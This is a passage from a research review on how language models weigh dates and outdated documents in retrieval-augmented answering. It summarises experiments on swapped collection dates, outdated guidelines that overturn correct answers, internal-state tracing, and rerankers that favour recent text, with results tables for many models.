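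The models might instead have been choosing the page with the earliest collection date. To test this, Oh and colleagues dated one revision to the day of the question and the other to the day before, using the 497 pages where both revisions were old enough. In Harris's case, the Columbus page would be dated 16 July and the Boston page 15 July. The date matching the question was now the later one, yet the models still lost 29.0 to 39.6 points when the older revision had that date.

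Both results would follow from a reasonable rule of using the last copy collected on or before the date asked about. That rule is the right way to answer a dated question when it is applied to revision timestamps, so the models may have been applying a sound procedure to the wrong field, the collection date. Qwen2.5-7B's results fit this explanation quite well. When the two revisions had collection dates one day and seven days after the date asked about, neither would qualify under the rule, and swapping the dates barely changed the model's answers.

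The other four models lost 28.2 to 38.9 points in that test when the older revision had the closer date, so their results need a further explanation. They may favour the closer date, or the earlier one when both fall after the question. Swapping dates that fall one and seven days before the question would help distinguish these possibilities, but Oh and colleagues did not run that test. Phi-4, Mistral and Qwen2.5-72B also lost 12 to 18 points more in the next-day swap than in the previous-day swap on the same pages. These three models therefore seem less likely to rely on a copy collected after the question date.

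The distance between the collection dates and the question date also matters. Oh and colleagues had fetched all the revisions for the 128-page test on 11 October 2026, between 178 and 755 days after the later question dates. They gave one revision that date and the other a date a week later, then swapped the dates. The scores changed by no more than 2.7 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Swaps on 262 pages from a second dataset, again with dates after the question, changed the scores of three models by less than one point. A general preference for earlier collection dates would have shown up in both tests. A week is long compared with one day but short compared with half a year, so the effect may depend on how close the dates are to the question in relative terms.

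The swap still caused a loss of 31.6 to 53.1 points when the question gave its date as "January 16, 2025" and the collection dates stayed in numerical form, so matching strings of digits don't fully explain the effect either. Phi-4's loss shrank by 11.3 points, which suggests that identical spelling accounts for part of the effect in that model. For the other four models, the change was too uncertain to interpret.

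### Instructions and labels

The simplest remedy, telling the model which date to ignore, made little difference. On the 128 pages, Oh and colleagues added an instruction to ignore the collection date when choosing between versions and rely on the text and the revision timestamp. Losses ranged from 37.9 to 50.8 points, compared with 37.9 to 52.7 with the original prompt. No model improved by more than about two points, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse.

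Another version of the prompt described both snippets as archived revisions of the same page. It explained that fetching an older revision later does not update its contents or make it replace a newer one. Without this explanation, a reader might think a page fetched on 16 July shows what the live site displayed that day. The models still lost 42.2 to 57.8 points, and Mistral's loss grew by 10.2 points.

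The remaining variants reworded the definitions in two ways, renamed the collection-date field, or moved it below the excerpt. Across all variants and models, only three differences from the original prompt remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and in all three cases the loss was larger. These results cover a handful of wordings and models that answered without reasoning first, so a better instruction may exist.

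The instructions may have failed because a date's purpose has little effect on these models. In a separate comparison on the 595 pages, Oh and colleagues first gave each revision the date of the benchmark question it answers. They then gave both revisions the later question date, so that the dates no longer distinguished them. For questions about the later date, scores fell by 5.5 to 25.4 points when the field was a collection date, 7.3 to 32.5 points when it was a publication date, and 7.6 to 25.4 points when it was an administrative date that the prompt described as irrelevant to freshness or validity.

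An irrelevant date therefore had about as much influence as a collection date. The full swap might also work with publication dates, but Oh and colleagues did not try it, and this comparison does not test it. They also left the revision timestamps visible during every swap, so the experiment does not show how strongly the models would follow a collection date without a competing timestamp.

### Reasoning and newer models

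Turning on Qwen3.5-35B's reasoning mode helped far more than any instruction. Oh and colleagues ran the model twice in each mode with the same sampling settings. Without reasoning, moving the question date to the older revision lowered accuracy by 30.1 points. With reasoning, accuracy fell by 11.1 points, from 72.1% to 60.9%. The two runs with reasoning lost 8.2 and 14.1 points, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain, but both losses were well below those without reasoning.

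Other models that reason before answering varied widely. Ministral-3-14B lost 13.1 points, while Nemotron-3-Nano lost 51.8, as much as the worst of the models that answered directly. These two models differ from Qwen3.5 in many ways besides reasoning, so only the Qwen comparison isolates the effect of reasoning.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions with every date in 2024 in the system prompt. Its accuracy varied more between dates when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The date changed the first words of the reasoning, and these small differences grew into different arguments and answers.

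The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of sensitivity. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured variation on questions where the date was irrelevant, and no date was consistently better than another. In a longer answer, an irrelevant date could affect more of the text. The collection-date swap pushes answers in a known direction, and a model that works through the evidence may identify the older page's collection date as irrelevant to its contents. Llama 3.1 8B is also older and smaller, and it reasoned only because it was prompted to.

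Oh and colleagues tested the most recent models in their study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on the 128 Wikipedia questions and the 128 invented records at high and low reasoning effort. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first when the newer revision carried the question date and then when the older one did.

| Model | Effort | Wikipedia pages | Invented records |
|---|---|---|---|
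| GPT-6 Astra | High | 67.6 / 66.4 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 66.4 / 65.6 | 100 / 99.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | High | 74.6 / 74.2 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Low | 71.5 / 69.1 | 100 / 85.9 |

None of the differences on Wikipedia pages is distinguishable from zero. Memory probably doesn't explain this stability, because without the documents GPT-6 Astra answered only 21.9% of the questions correctly at high effort, and Claude Fable 5.1 only 7.8%. The effects were also just as small on the pages that each model had got wrong from memory.

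The only sizeable drop was Claude Fable 5.1's 14.1 points on invented records at low effort, and it mostly reflects the strict scoring. Of the model's 256 answers when the older version carried the question date, 220 matched the current answer exactly, 14 gave it with extra text, 21 mentioned both answers, and one gave only the outdated answer. Mentioning both is less useful than making a clear choice, but it is a much milder failure than usually giving the outdated answer, as the five open-weight models did.

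The strict scoring also lowers GPT-6 Astra's and Claude Fable 5.1's scores on the Wikipedia pages. If longer answers count as correct when they contain the current name and not the old one, both models score between 81% and 84% at high effort. These tests can't show whether reasoning protects the models, because GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off and Claude Fable 5.1 always adjusts how much it reasons.

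### How often collection dates reach a prompt

How much the swap matters in practice depends on how often models see collection dates, which nobody appears to have measured. Several tools make these dates available. Firecrawl, a web-scraping service, can return the time of its previous visit to a page. Brave's news search returns the page's own date and the date of the last fetch in separate fields, so a developer can pass only the page's own date to the model.

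Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a feature that lets Claude read web pages, describes a field called "retrieved_at", the same name Oh and colleagues used in their prompts. Anthropic does not state whether Claude sees the field or only the developer does. The tool stores copies of pages, so the text it returns may not be the latest version. By contrast, Anthropic's *web search tool* reports when a site was last updated, which is a publication date in the sense used here.

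Developers can also pass such dates on without intending to. LlamaIndex is a widely used toolkit for building RAG systems, and the text it prepares for the language model includes any metadata the developer has set, unless the developer excludes it. According to LlamaIndex, its file reader attaches the dates each file was created, modified and last accessed. The creation date of a downloaded file is often the day it was downloaded. The software can hide individual fields, so an attached date may not reach the model.

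The dates in the experiment are plausible for live systems. Most questions are about the present, so a page fetched on demand has the same date as the question. If a system fetches an old mirror of a page today and already holds a copy of the current version collected yesterday, the old version has the later date, which is the harmful pattern in the previous-day swap. This can happen only when the system retrieves both versions, and the experiment does not show how often it does.

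Perhaps more often, a system collects all its documents on one day. Oh and colleagues tested this case on the 128 pages by adding a field with the real collection date, 11 October 2026, to both revisions. The five open-weight models scored 3.5 to 15.2 points lower than without the field, a statistically significant loss for Phi-4, Mistral and Qwen2.5-72B. Part of the loss came from including the field at all, since scores also fell by 1.2 to 8.6 points when it contained the word "unknown" instead of a date. Leaving collection dates out of the prompt is therefore a sensible default for models like these.

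Leaving out the dates does not fully solve the problem, because the models also struggled to choose between undated revisions. On questions about the earlier date, when the newer revision did not yet exist, Qwen2.5-72B was right only 53.9% of the time if shown both revisions. Oh and colleagues then had a program select the latest revision dated on or before the question date and show the model only that one. Qwen2.5-72B's score rose to 68.9%, and the five models gained between 15.0 and 30.9 points. This method works only if the system knows that the two texts are versions of the same page. It can also discard a later revision that corrects a mistake in the earlier one.

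## Experiments on whether models notice that a document has expired

In the swap experiments, the prompt always included the current revision, so the model could read the right answer. But a search may return only an old page. The model then has to work out that the page no longer applies and go against the only evidence in the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with recommendations and rules that had once been correct.

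The researchers collected 317 reversals, cases in which a newer answer replaced an older one: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, doctors once routinely gave beta-blockers after a heart attack even to patients whose hearts still pumped well, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. Each item has a question, a current answer, a superseded answer and a document supporting each answer. The documents draw on official sources but are very short, with little more than a year and a recommended action. A real guideline would be much longer and might contain other signs of its age.

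### Right answers that an old document overturns

The main measure is the *poisoning rate*:

poisoning rate = (right answers that become wrong with the outdated document) / (answers that were right without any document).

The rate does not involve an attacker, despite its name. It excludes questions that the model gets wrong without retrieved passages, so it measures the harm done by retrieval and not gaps in the model's knowledge.

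The plainest prompt introduced the recommendation as retrieved documentation from a given year and did not ask the model to trust it. On the medical questions, this prompt overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. In the other three fields, the rates were 15% to 17% for Llama and 29% to 44% for Qwen. When the prompt also told the models to follow the documentation if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the medical rates rose to 66% and 75%. In both models, the instruction made 19 answers worse and none better.

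The lower figures are a better measure of misplaced trust, because a model that obeys the instruction has to give the outdated answer. But even the lower figures don't isolate failures to use dates. The prompt that Ahmed and colleagues published includes the document's year but not the current date, so the model has to guess how old the document is. Some answers might also change when any extra text is added to the prompt, and testing with an unrelated document would show how many.

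The next table gives the rates with the instruction. GPT-5.5 appears to have received the same wording, though the paper does not state this explicitly.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39/51) | 62% (34/55) | 35% (17/48) | 54% (20/37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47/55) | 61% (33/54) | 25% (12/48) | 41% (16/39) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37/56) | 20% (12/60) | 29% (11/38) | 42% (20/48) |
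| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58/64) | 35% (26/75) | 17% (7/42) | 41% (21/51) |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% (74/83) | 26% (12/46) | 11% (2/18) | 13% (2/15) |

Neither size nor knowledge reliably protected models from outdated documents. The larger model in each family did worse than the smaller one in medicine but better in software. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every field without a document, but the outdated document still overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine. Its other results are based on few questions. It is unclear why models did so much worse in medicine than in software.

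GPT-4o sorted the free-text answers into current, superseded and unclear. In a sample of 200 answers, it agreed with the final human labels on 92.5% overall but on only 84% of those about platform policy, so the last column is the least certain.

For comparison, Ahmed and colleagues gave six Qwen and Llama models the current document for each medical question, again telling them to follow it. The document corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that the models had got wrong unaided and overturned none of the right ones. The models can clearly use a document, but this result doesn't show that they can tell a current document from an old one, since a model that followed every document would score just as well. Under the same instruction, the outdated documents changed only 66% to 91% of the answers that the models had got right unaided. The lower range may reflect some resistance, but the two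 ranges cover different questions.

### The label "most current"

One version of the prompt falsely introduced the old recommendation as the "most current" documentation, next to the document's real year. Ahmed and colleagues tested the label and the instruction separately and together on the medical questions that each model had answered correctly without a document.

| Introduction to the document | No instruction | Told to follow the document |
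|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with the year | 37% / 30% | 75% / 66% |
| "Most current", with the year | 61% / 34% | 76% / 66% |

*Poisoning rates for Qwen2.5-7B / Llama-3.1-8B, on 51 and 53 questions.*

Once the models had been told to follow the document, the label had no detectable effect. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the label does not cause the poisoning. That holds for the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column, where the models had no such instruction, the label raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61%, a statistically significant increase. Llama's rise of four points was not significant. So, for at least one small model, two words of update wording can have a large effect when nothing else in the prompt settles how far to trust a document. The right-hand column is also a weak test, because most answers were already wrong and a sample of about 50 questions is too small to rule out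 a moderate effect.

A further experiment suggests that labelling a document as possibly outdated does not by itself stop a model from being misled by it. Given the source and question dates, Qwen2.5-7B labelled 86 of the 87 current medical documents "current", but only 10 of the outdated ones. It labelled 76 of the outdated ones "uncertain". When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it still failed on 36 of the 49 questions where it had given the "uncertain" label. Llama-3.1-8B labelled every outdated document "superseded" and then failed on 35 of 53 questions. It also labelled 39 of the 87 current documents "superseded", so the label is weaker evidence that it could tell which documents were outdated.

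### The same document on two dates

The poisoning tests compare documents with different contents. A stricter test keeps the document the same and changes the question date. Ahmed and colleagues did this for 50 reversed recommendations whose official sources clearly show when the old version stopped applying. Each model received the same old document, question, answer options and instructions twice, once with a question date before that point and once with a later one. Each time, it had to judge whether the document applied and choose between the old and the current answer.

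The *applicability gap* measures how far the model's choice follows the change:

applicability gap = (share of old answers while the document is valid) − (share of old answers after it has expired).

A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and a model that gives the same answer on both dates scores 0. A low score can mean either that the model followed the old document throughout or that it gave the modern answer even for a date when the old one was still correct.

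The test had three formats. In the first, the model saw only the dates. In the other two, the prompt also stated when the old recommendation stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | Boundary in a sentence | Boundary in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
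| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B made 6 of the 50 switches and Llama-3.1-70B made 7. When the prompt stated the boundary, either in a sentence or in a table, Qwen made all 50, while Llama made 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table. The small models improved much less, even though the prompt contained everything they needed.

Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as a gap between having temporal information and using it. But part of the gap is unavoidable, because the two dates alone don't show whether a recommendation is still valid. Suppose that a certain kind of recommendation lasts 20 years on average and ends at a constant rate. A recommendation then has a 95% chance of still being valid one year after publication, and a 78% chance after five years. A perfect reasoner who had never heard of the reversal would therefore trust the document on both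 dates and score 0. To be justified in switching, it would have to know about the reversal and roughly when it happened.

The models often did not know about recent reversals. Without documents, the 12 models in the medical tests correctly answered 88% to 100% of questions about long-settled reversals, but only 61% to 90% of questions about recent ones. Llama 3.1's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, too early to cover, for example, the 2024 ruling on deference to federal agencies. The date test used the same 50 reversals for every model, whether or not the model knew about them. Scoring only the reversals that a model could date correctly from memory would separate missing knowledge from a failure to use it. Missing knowledge is a weaker explanation for the results of the poisoning tests, because the model had given the current answer when asked without a document.

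### When no document supports the old answer

Research on facts held in a model's weights suggests that a date can have a strong effect if the model has already learned both answers. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where four small models had learned an office-holder's name but ranked the predecessor's name higher. Adding a phrase such as "As of 2024" to the question put the newer name first in 61% to 81% of these cases. No retrieved text supported the old name, so the date only had to change which of the two learned names ranked first.

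The same pattern appears in much newer models. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on a reform of 1 July 2025 that reduced Vietnam's provinces from 63 to 34. At least 20 of the models had learned about the reform. But when asked without documents which province an old address belongs to, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of answers. Adding a month and year to the question raised this share to as much as 100%.

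The position of the date also mattered. When the system prompt gave today's date and reasoning was turned off, 10 of 12 models still named only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. When reasoning was on and the question itself began "as of" a later date, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. This comparison used only 80 addresses and single runs, but it suggests that some models treat a date in the system prompt as irrelevant and a date in the question as part of what they have to answer.

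Dates can therefore help a model recall a newer fact it already knows. But a retrieved document adds support for the old fact, and the prompts in the expiry test gave models no reason to discount the document until they stated the expiry boundary.

### Swapping internal states

Ahmed and colleagues also looked inside the two large models to see how the question date affects the answer. They ran each model on two prompts that differed only in that date, then copied the activations at the date's position from one run into the other, leaving the text unchanged. They measured how much this widened the gap between the scores of the old and current answers.

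With the copied state, the models answered almost exactly as if the date itself had changed. In Qwen2.5-72B, the copy shifted the balance by 23.08 points on the model's internal scale, compared with 23.07 when the date actually changed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 7.82 and 7.78. Copying the state at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect.

The close match is not very surprising, because Ahmed and colleagues made this copy at the first layer, where the state at the date's position contains little except the date. Copying that state is nearly the same as retyping the date. Their tracing of later layers is more informative. The date's influence reaches the position where the model chooses its answer about halfway through Llama's 80 layers and about three quarters of the way through Qwen's.

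These results come from up to 20 reversals per model, chosen because the model already preferred the right answer on each date, so they explain successful switches but not what goes wrong in the others. They also have not led to a remedy. When Ahmed and colleagues pushed the internal state of a Qwen model towards current answers, they corrected at most 2 of 14 poisoned answers in medicine and 1 of 14 in law, no more than random pushes could.

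### Why swapped collection dates had larger effects

Dates alone changed few answers in the expiry test, but Oh and colleagues cut Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy by 48.8 points by swapping two collection dates that were one day apart. Both studies tested this model, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks.

In the swap, the prompt contains both answers, and one of them has the same date as the question. A model can choose that answer by matching the dates, without knowing anything about the subject. In the expiry test, the prompt contains only one document, which supports the old answer. Moving the question date later makes the document look older but doesn't supply the new answer, so the model has to judge whether something happened between the document's date and the question's date.

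The weak effect of swapping collection dates months after the question fits this account. Phan and Nguyen also found that dates had a weak effect when they showed seven small models an old and a new passage about the same Vietnamese district or province. Between 14% and 30% of answers were outdated, and adding each passage's date lowered this by at most 4 percentage points. The dates were accurate, but none matched the date in the question. Five larger or newer models that knew about the reform, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time when the passages were undated.

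Even without dates, competing versions of a fact can also cause errors. Ouyang and colleagues found that outdated passages could mislead models even when current information was available. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, in prompts of equal size, an obsolete version of a fact reduced two Qwen models' accuracy more than an unrelated statement did. Every answer that became wrong in that comparison switched to the obsolete value.

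Qwen2.5-72B's perfect score with a stated boundary shows that it can compare dates, but in the swap it compared the wrong ones. An instruction to ignore collection dates failed where a stated boundary worked, perhaps because the instruction removed one reason for choosing a text without giving another. Oh and colleagues point out that even the prompt that identified both texts as archived revisions did not state when the facts in them stopped being true. Explicit status helps in other settings too. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) found in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* that models checking citations caught nearly every replaced document when a correct record listed the replacement.

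Adding a validity boundary to the two revisions and then swapping their collection dates would test this account. If the account is right, the boundary should remove most of the loss in the 72B model but less of it in the 7B model. Neither team reports such a test.

### Amended rules and newer models

Ahmed and colleagues did not run the two-date test on any model newer than Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The closest evidence for later models comes from *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026), which examines what happens when the wrong version of a rule is placed beside the right one. Its 3,050 questions cover Bangladeshi customs rules, where each amendment specifies what it replaces and when it takes effect. The study tested nine models with reasoning turned on, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

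When the prompt contained the right documents, the models found the rule in force on a given date for 52% to 75% of questions. In another set of 116 questions, the prompt contained both the right documents and a confident statement of the wrong version, and scores ranged from 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 27.6% for Kimi K2.5. The drop is too large to dismiss, but the misleading statement may not account for all of it, because the two sets contain different questions and the scoring gives no credit to an answer with a wrong date when the reference answer has only one date.

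These models are newer than most of those in the poisoning tests, so the problem continued after the 2024 generation. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 resisted misleading collection dates, but that test gave them both revisions with accurate timestamps. It is unknown how either model would treat an expired document on its own.

### Filtering by date before the model answers

If a model cannot be relied on to reject an old document, a system can try to keep the document away from it. Ahmed and colleagues built a collection with one current and two outdated documents for each reversal, and a reranker that scores them by a fixed formula:

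0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains wording about replacing something earlier.

Recency ranges from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The reranker lowered the share of wrong answers in all four comparisons when the dates were accurate.

| Field and model | Similarity only | With the reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
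| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

The reductions range from 4.6 to 10.0 points, and all but the smallest are statistically significant. Ahmed and colleagues call these poisoning rates, but the number of stored answers matches the full set of 187 law and medical questions. The rates therefore seem to include questions the models would have got wrong without documents, and they are not directly comparable with the earlier rates.

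More than half the answers were still wrong after reranking, possibly in part because of how the formula scales recency. If the collection spans 40 years, two documents five years apart differ by only 0.06 in the final score, and a slightly closer match in wording can outweigh that. A simpler experiment with a strict preference for the newer document reduced poisoning from 16 of 66 answers to none for GPT-4o, and from 27 of 77 to none for a Claude model. Those are best-case results, because the dates were right and the newest document was always correct.

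Without dates, the reranker improved three of the four comparisons by 1 to 4 points and made the fourth about a point worse. With incorrect dates, it never selected the current document in any field, which was worse than ignoring dates.

The design also leaves out questions for which the older document is the right one. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) gives the example of a negligence trial in which the court has to judge a doctor by the medical knowledge available at the time of treatment. A system that relied on the newest guideline would hold the doctor to advice that did not yet exist. The system in *Asking For An Old Friend* extracts the date of the events in a legal question, then filters out versions of the law that were not in force on that day. This substantially improved answers to questions about both old and recently amended German statutes, but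 it requires a collection that records when each version applied.

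## Whether preferring newer passages makes answers more accurate

The date-based reranker that Ahmed and colleagues tested reduced errors about rules and recommendations that had since changed. This is the easiest case for such a method, because the newest relevant document is always the right one. The same is true in most benchmarks of changing facts, so they can easily miss the problems that a preference for newer text causes. It can push the right passage out of the search results, and it can lead to wrong answers when an older passage is correct.

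### What dates added to FreshPrompt

FreshPrompt, an early method from Vu and colleagues, gives a model dated evidence in time order. In April 2023 it raised GPT-4's accuracy on FreshQA from 28.6% to 75.6% under strict grading, which gives no credit to an answer containing any false or outdated statement. Most of this gain probably came from having search results, since GPT-4's own knowledge ended in 2021 and it scored 74.0% with undated snippets in Google's order.

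The small gain from sorting those snippets from oldest to newest, described earlier, came entirely from false-premise questions, since accuracy on valid-premise questions was 75.5% in both orders. Adding each snippet's source, date and highlighted words brought four more correct answers out of 500. Accuracy rose most on slow-changing questions, from 74.4% to 77.6%, but the test does not show how much of this was due to the date. On never-changing questions, accuracy was 94.4% both with the full method and with undated snippets in Google's order, so the dates did not visibly reduce it.

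FreshPrompt sorts the results by date and keeps only the newest, ten by default for GPT-4. When Vu and colleagues kept only the newest result, overall accuracy fell to 61.4%, and accuracy on fast-changing questions fell from 59.2% to 40.0%. With fifteen results, overall accuracy rose to 77.6%. The newest result may often have been a poor match for the question, and any single result would probably have done worse than ten. Still, FreshPrompt's success better supports showing a model several passages than trusting the latest one.

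### The cost of one outdated passage

A later paper, HoH, looked more closely at what happens when a model receives old and new versions of a fact together. Ouyang and colleagues compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and extracted about 3.7 million pairs of changed sentences. Simple rules removed three quarters of the pairs, including those with spelling corrections or changed pronouns. A small trained classifier then removed 86% of the rest, which it classified as leaving the facts unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B turned the remaining pairs into questions, each with a current answer and an outdated one that contradicts it. One question is who holds the office of Master of the Horse in the British royal household. The answer is Lord de Mauley in the June snapshot and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July snapshot.

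The benchmark contains 96,124 questions, of which the main experiments used 10,000. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with admissions of uncertainty counting as zero. The prompt gives a date for every document and asks for current information. In the published examples, the documents' dates match those of the monthly snapshots. These dates put the two versions in the right order, but they are tidier than the dates on real web pages.

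The next table compares prompts with three passages each, one of which contains the right answer. The "related" passages resemble the question but don't answer it.

| Model | Right passage, two related | Right passage, one outdated, one related |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.1 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 63.3 |

*HoH scores, with passages in order of relevance. The GPT-4o test used 1,000 questions.*

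Replacing one related passage with an outdated one lowered scores by 22 to 39 points. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of wrong answers rose from 4.3% to 14.1%. Adding more related passages lowered scores little by comparison, as this model scored 89.1 with one and 88.0 with six.

The models did far worse when the right passage was missing. Given an outdated passage and two related ones, Llama 3.1 70B got 81% of questions wrong. With no documents, it got only 29% wrong, because it usually said it was unsure. These results are a good reason to keep outdated passages away from a model like this, if the search can do so without losing the right ones.

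### What a search loses by favouring newer pages

HoH's own search engine, which lowers a document's score as the document ages, shows how hard that is. The table gives the share of questions for which its results included a document with the right answer or one with the outdated answer.

| Results examined | Right, no decay | Outdated, no decay | Right, with decay | Outdated, with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
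| Top 5 | 87% | 88% | 70% | 50% |
| Top 20 | 94% | 94% | 78% | 59% |
| Top 50 | 96% | 97% | 83% | 65% |

With the decay, far fewer questions had an outdated document in the top five, but the right document also dropped out of the top five for about one question in six. Looking further down the list recovered only some of these documents. This is probably because the penalty depends on a page's age, not on whether a newer version exists. If a fact changed in July and has stayed the same since, the right page is dated July, and October pages on similar subjects can rank above it.

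HoH's other scores allow a rough estimate of whether removing outdated passages makes up for losing some correct ones. For Llama 3.1 70B, removing only the outdated passage raises the score by about 22 points (67 to 89). Removing both lowers it by about 86, because the model scores −19 without documents. The estimate assumes, in the decay's favour, that whenever it removes the correct passage it also removes the outdated one. It would then remove both for 17% of questions and only the outdated passage for another 22%, lowering the average score by about 10 points. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same calculation gives a gain of about 2 points, since outdated text harms this model more and it nearly always admits uncertainty when it has no documents. The estimate ignores the effect of the other passages in the prompt, but it suggests that an aggressive date filter can hurt a stronger model more.

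More elaborate methods had the same problem. Ouyang and colleagues tested TempRALM, which adds a date score to the similarity score, and MRAG, which combines separate modules for meaning and time. With one of their two embedding models (programs that represent the meaning of text as numbers), the baseline's top five passages included the right one for 73% of questions and an outdated one for 55%. TempRALM reduced these figures to 47% and 24%, and MRAG to 32% and 6%.

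The result of any such method depends heavily on its settings. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* scores documents by the formula

0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days / 14).

The formula adds 0.3 to the score of a document from today, 0.15 to one from two weeks ago, and almost nothing to one from last year. One-year-old and ten-year-old pages therefore get almost the same boost, while a page from today can outrank either of them even if its similarity is 0.4 lower. That may suit security alerts, but it would be a poor way to rank pages about tax law.

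With settings tuned to a database of software vulnerabilities, the method put the newest relevant item in the top ten for 60% of queries. Ranking by similarity alone never did so, and sorting the most similar items by date did so for 20%. On a large log of computer logons, the method found the newest item for none of the queries with the default weight and for all of them with a tuned weight. These figures measure whether the newest relevant item appears, not whether answers are accurate, and finding that item helps only if the user needs the newest one.

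Sorting by date alone is even cruder. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tested a system that reorders retrieved statements by when it stored them (a collection date in the sense used here), which can place less relevant statements first. The paper also tested a reranker instructed to favour recent relevant statements, but it could still fail to select the right value. Both results concern particular implementations with small Qwen2.5 models.

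### Newest first or oldest first

If the search returns both the correct passage and the outdated one, the system still has to choose which to put first in the prompt. HoH tested the effect of this order with only those two passages, each labeled with its date.

| Model | By relevance | Newest first | Oldest first | Average of the two date orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0 | 83.9 | 61.0 | 72.5 |
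| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9 | 55.6 | 44.6 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9 | 7.8 | 61.5 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.5 | 58.0 | 71.4 | 64.7 |

Llama 3.1 70B did 23 points better with the newest passage first, and Qwen2.5 7B did 54 points worse. Only the order of the passages changed, so these results don't show that Llama prefers new text or that Qwen prefers old text. The newer passage was always right, so putting it first also put the right answer first. The Llama models apparently gave more weight to the first passage, and Qwen and GPT-4o to the last.

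Averaging the two orders removes most of this position advantage. The averages are close to the scores for relevance order, as expected if relevance put the right passage first about half the time. They are also well below the scores without an outdated passage, so using the best order for a given model hides some of the harm without removing its cause. The averages don't isolate the effect of the dates. To measure that, Ouyang and colleagues would have had to keep each passage in place and swap or remove the dates.

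The effect of passage order also depends on what else is in the prompt. With five related passages added, GPT-4o's gap between the two orders shrank from 13 points to 0.5 (60.9 with the newest first, 61.4 with the oldest first), while Llama 3.1 70B still had a gap of 24 points. No order in the table is best for all of these older models, so a developer who uses one of them can reasonably test both.

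### Newer models and rapidly changing facts

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) tested models from earlier that year. One part of the study used live web search and the other used fixed sets of documents, both with the same 144 questions. Of these, 49 came from FreshQA, 64 from SealQA and 31 from InfoDeepSeek, a benchmark for models that search in several steps.

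With live search and high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% of questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 49.3%. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 40.3%. The quality of the search tool mattered a great deal. GPT-5.4 did worse with the search services Tavily (41.0%) and DuckDuckGo (36.1%) than with no search at all (48.6%).

Hu and colleagues then looked for the causes of the two best models' wrong answers. They first checked whether the search had found all the necessary evidence, either on the expected pages or elsewhere. Separately, they gave the model only the necessary evidence and asked again. If it still failed, they classed the error as an interpretation failure. If it succeeded, they put back the other retrieved pages and counted a new failure as distraction. A wrong answer could involve both a search failure and a reasoning failure.

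For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the reviewed failures involved a problem after retrieval and 27.8% involved a problem before or during it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Judging by the percentages and significance tests, only 18 GPT-5.4 cases and 26 Gemini cases were reviewed, so the figures are imprecise, but the difference is large for both models. Distraction by conflicting pages was the main cause, and better search alone would not have prevented most of these errors.

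The review also found errors in the benchmarks' reference answers. In 76% of these cases, the correct answer had changed since it was recorded, so a model that correctly followed a newer page would have lost credit. An outdated benchmark of changing facts can therefore understate the value of newer text.

The second part covers which kinds of page distract models. Hu and colleagues first found that nearly all the misleading documents in HoH and another benchmark, LongSeal, were older than the right one, so a model could succeed by always choosing the newest. They then added newer pages that answer a slightly different question. For a question about the record number of Album of the Year wins, for example, a 2026 page about the record among artists can look like an update, although sound engineers also receive the award and may hold the overall record. The harder mixtures also include old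 pages with recent dates and invented claims.

| Pages beside the right evidence | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Outdated | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Outdated and off-target | 55.6% | 61.8% |
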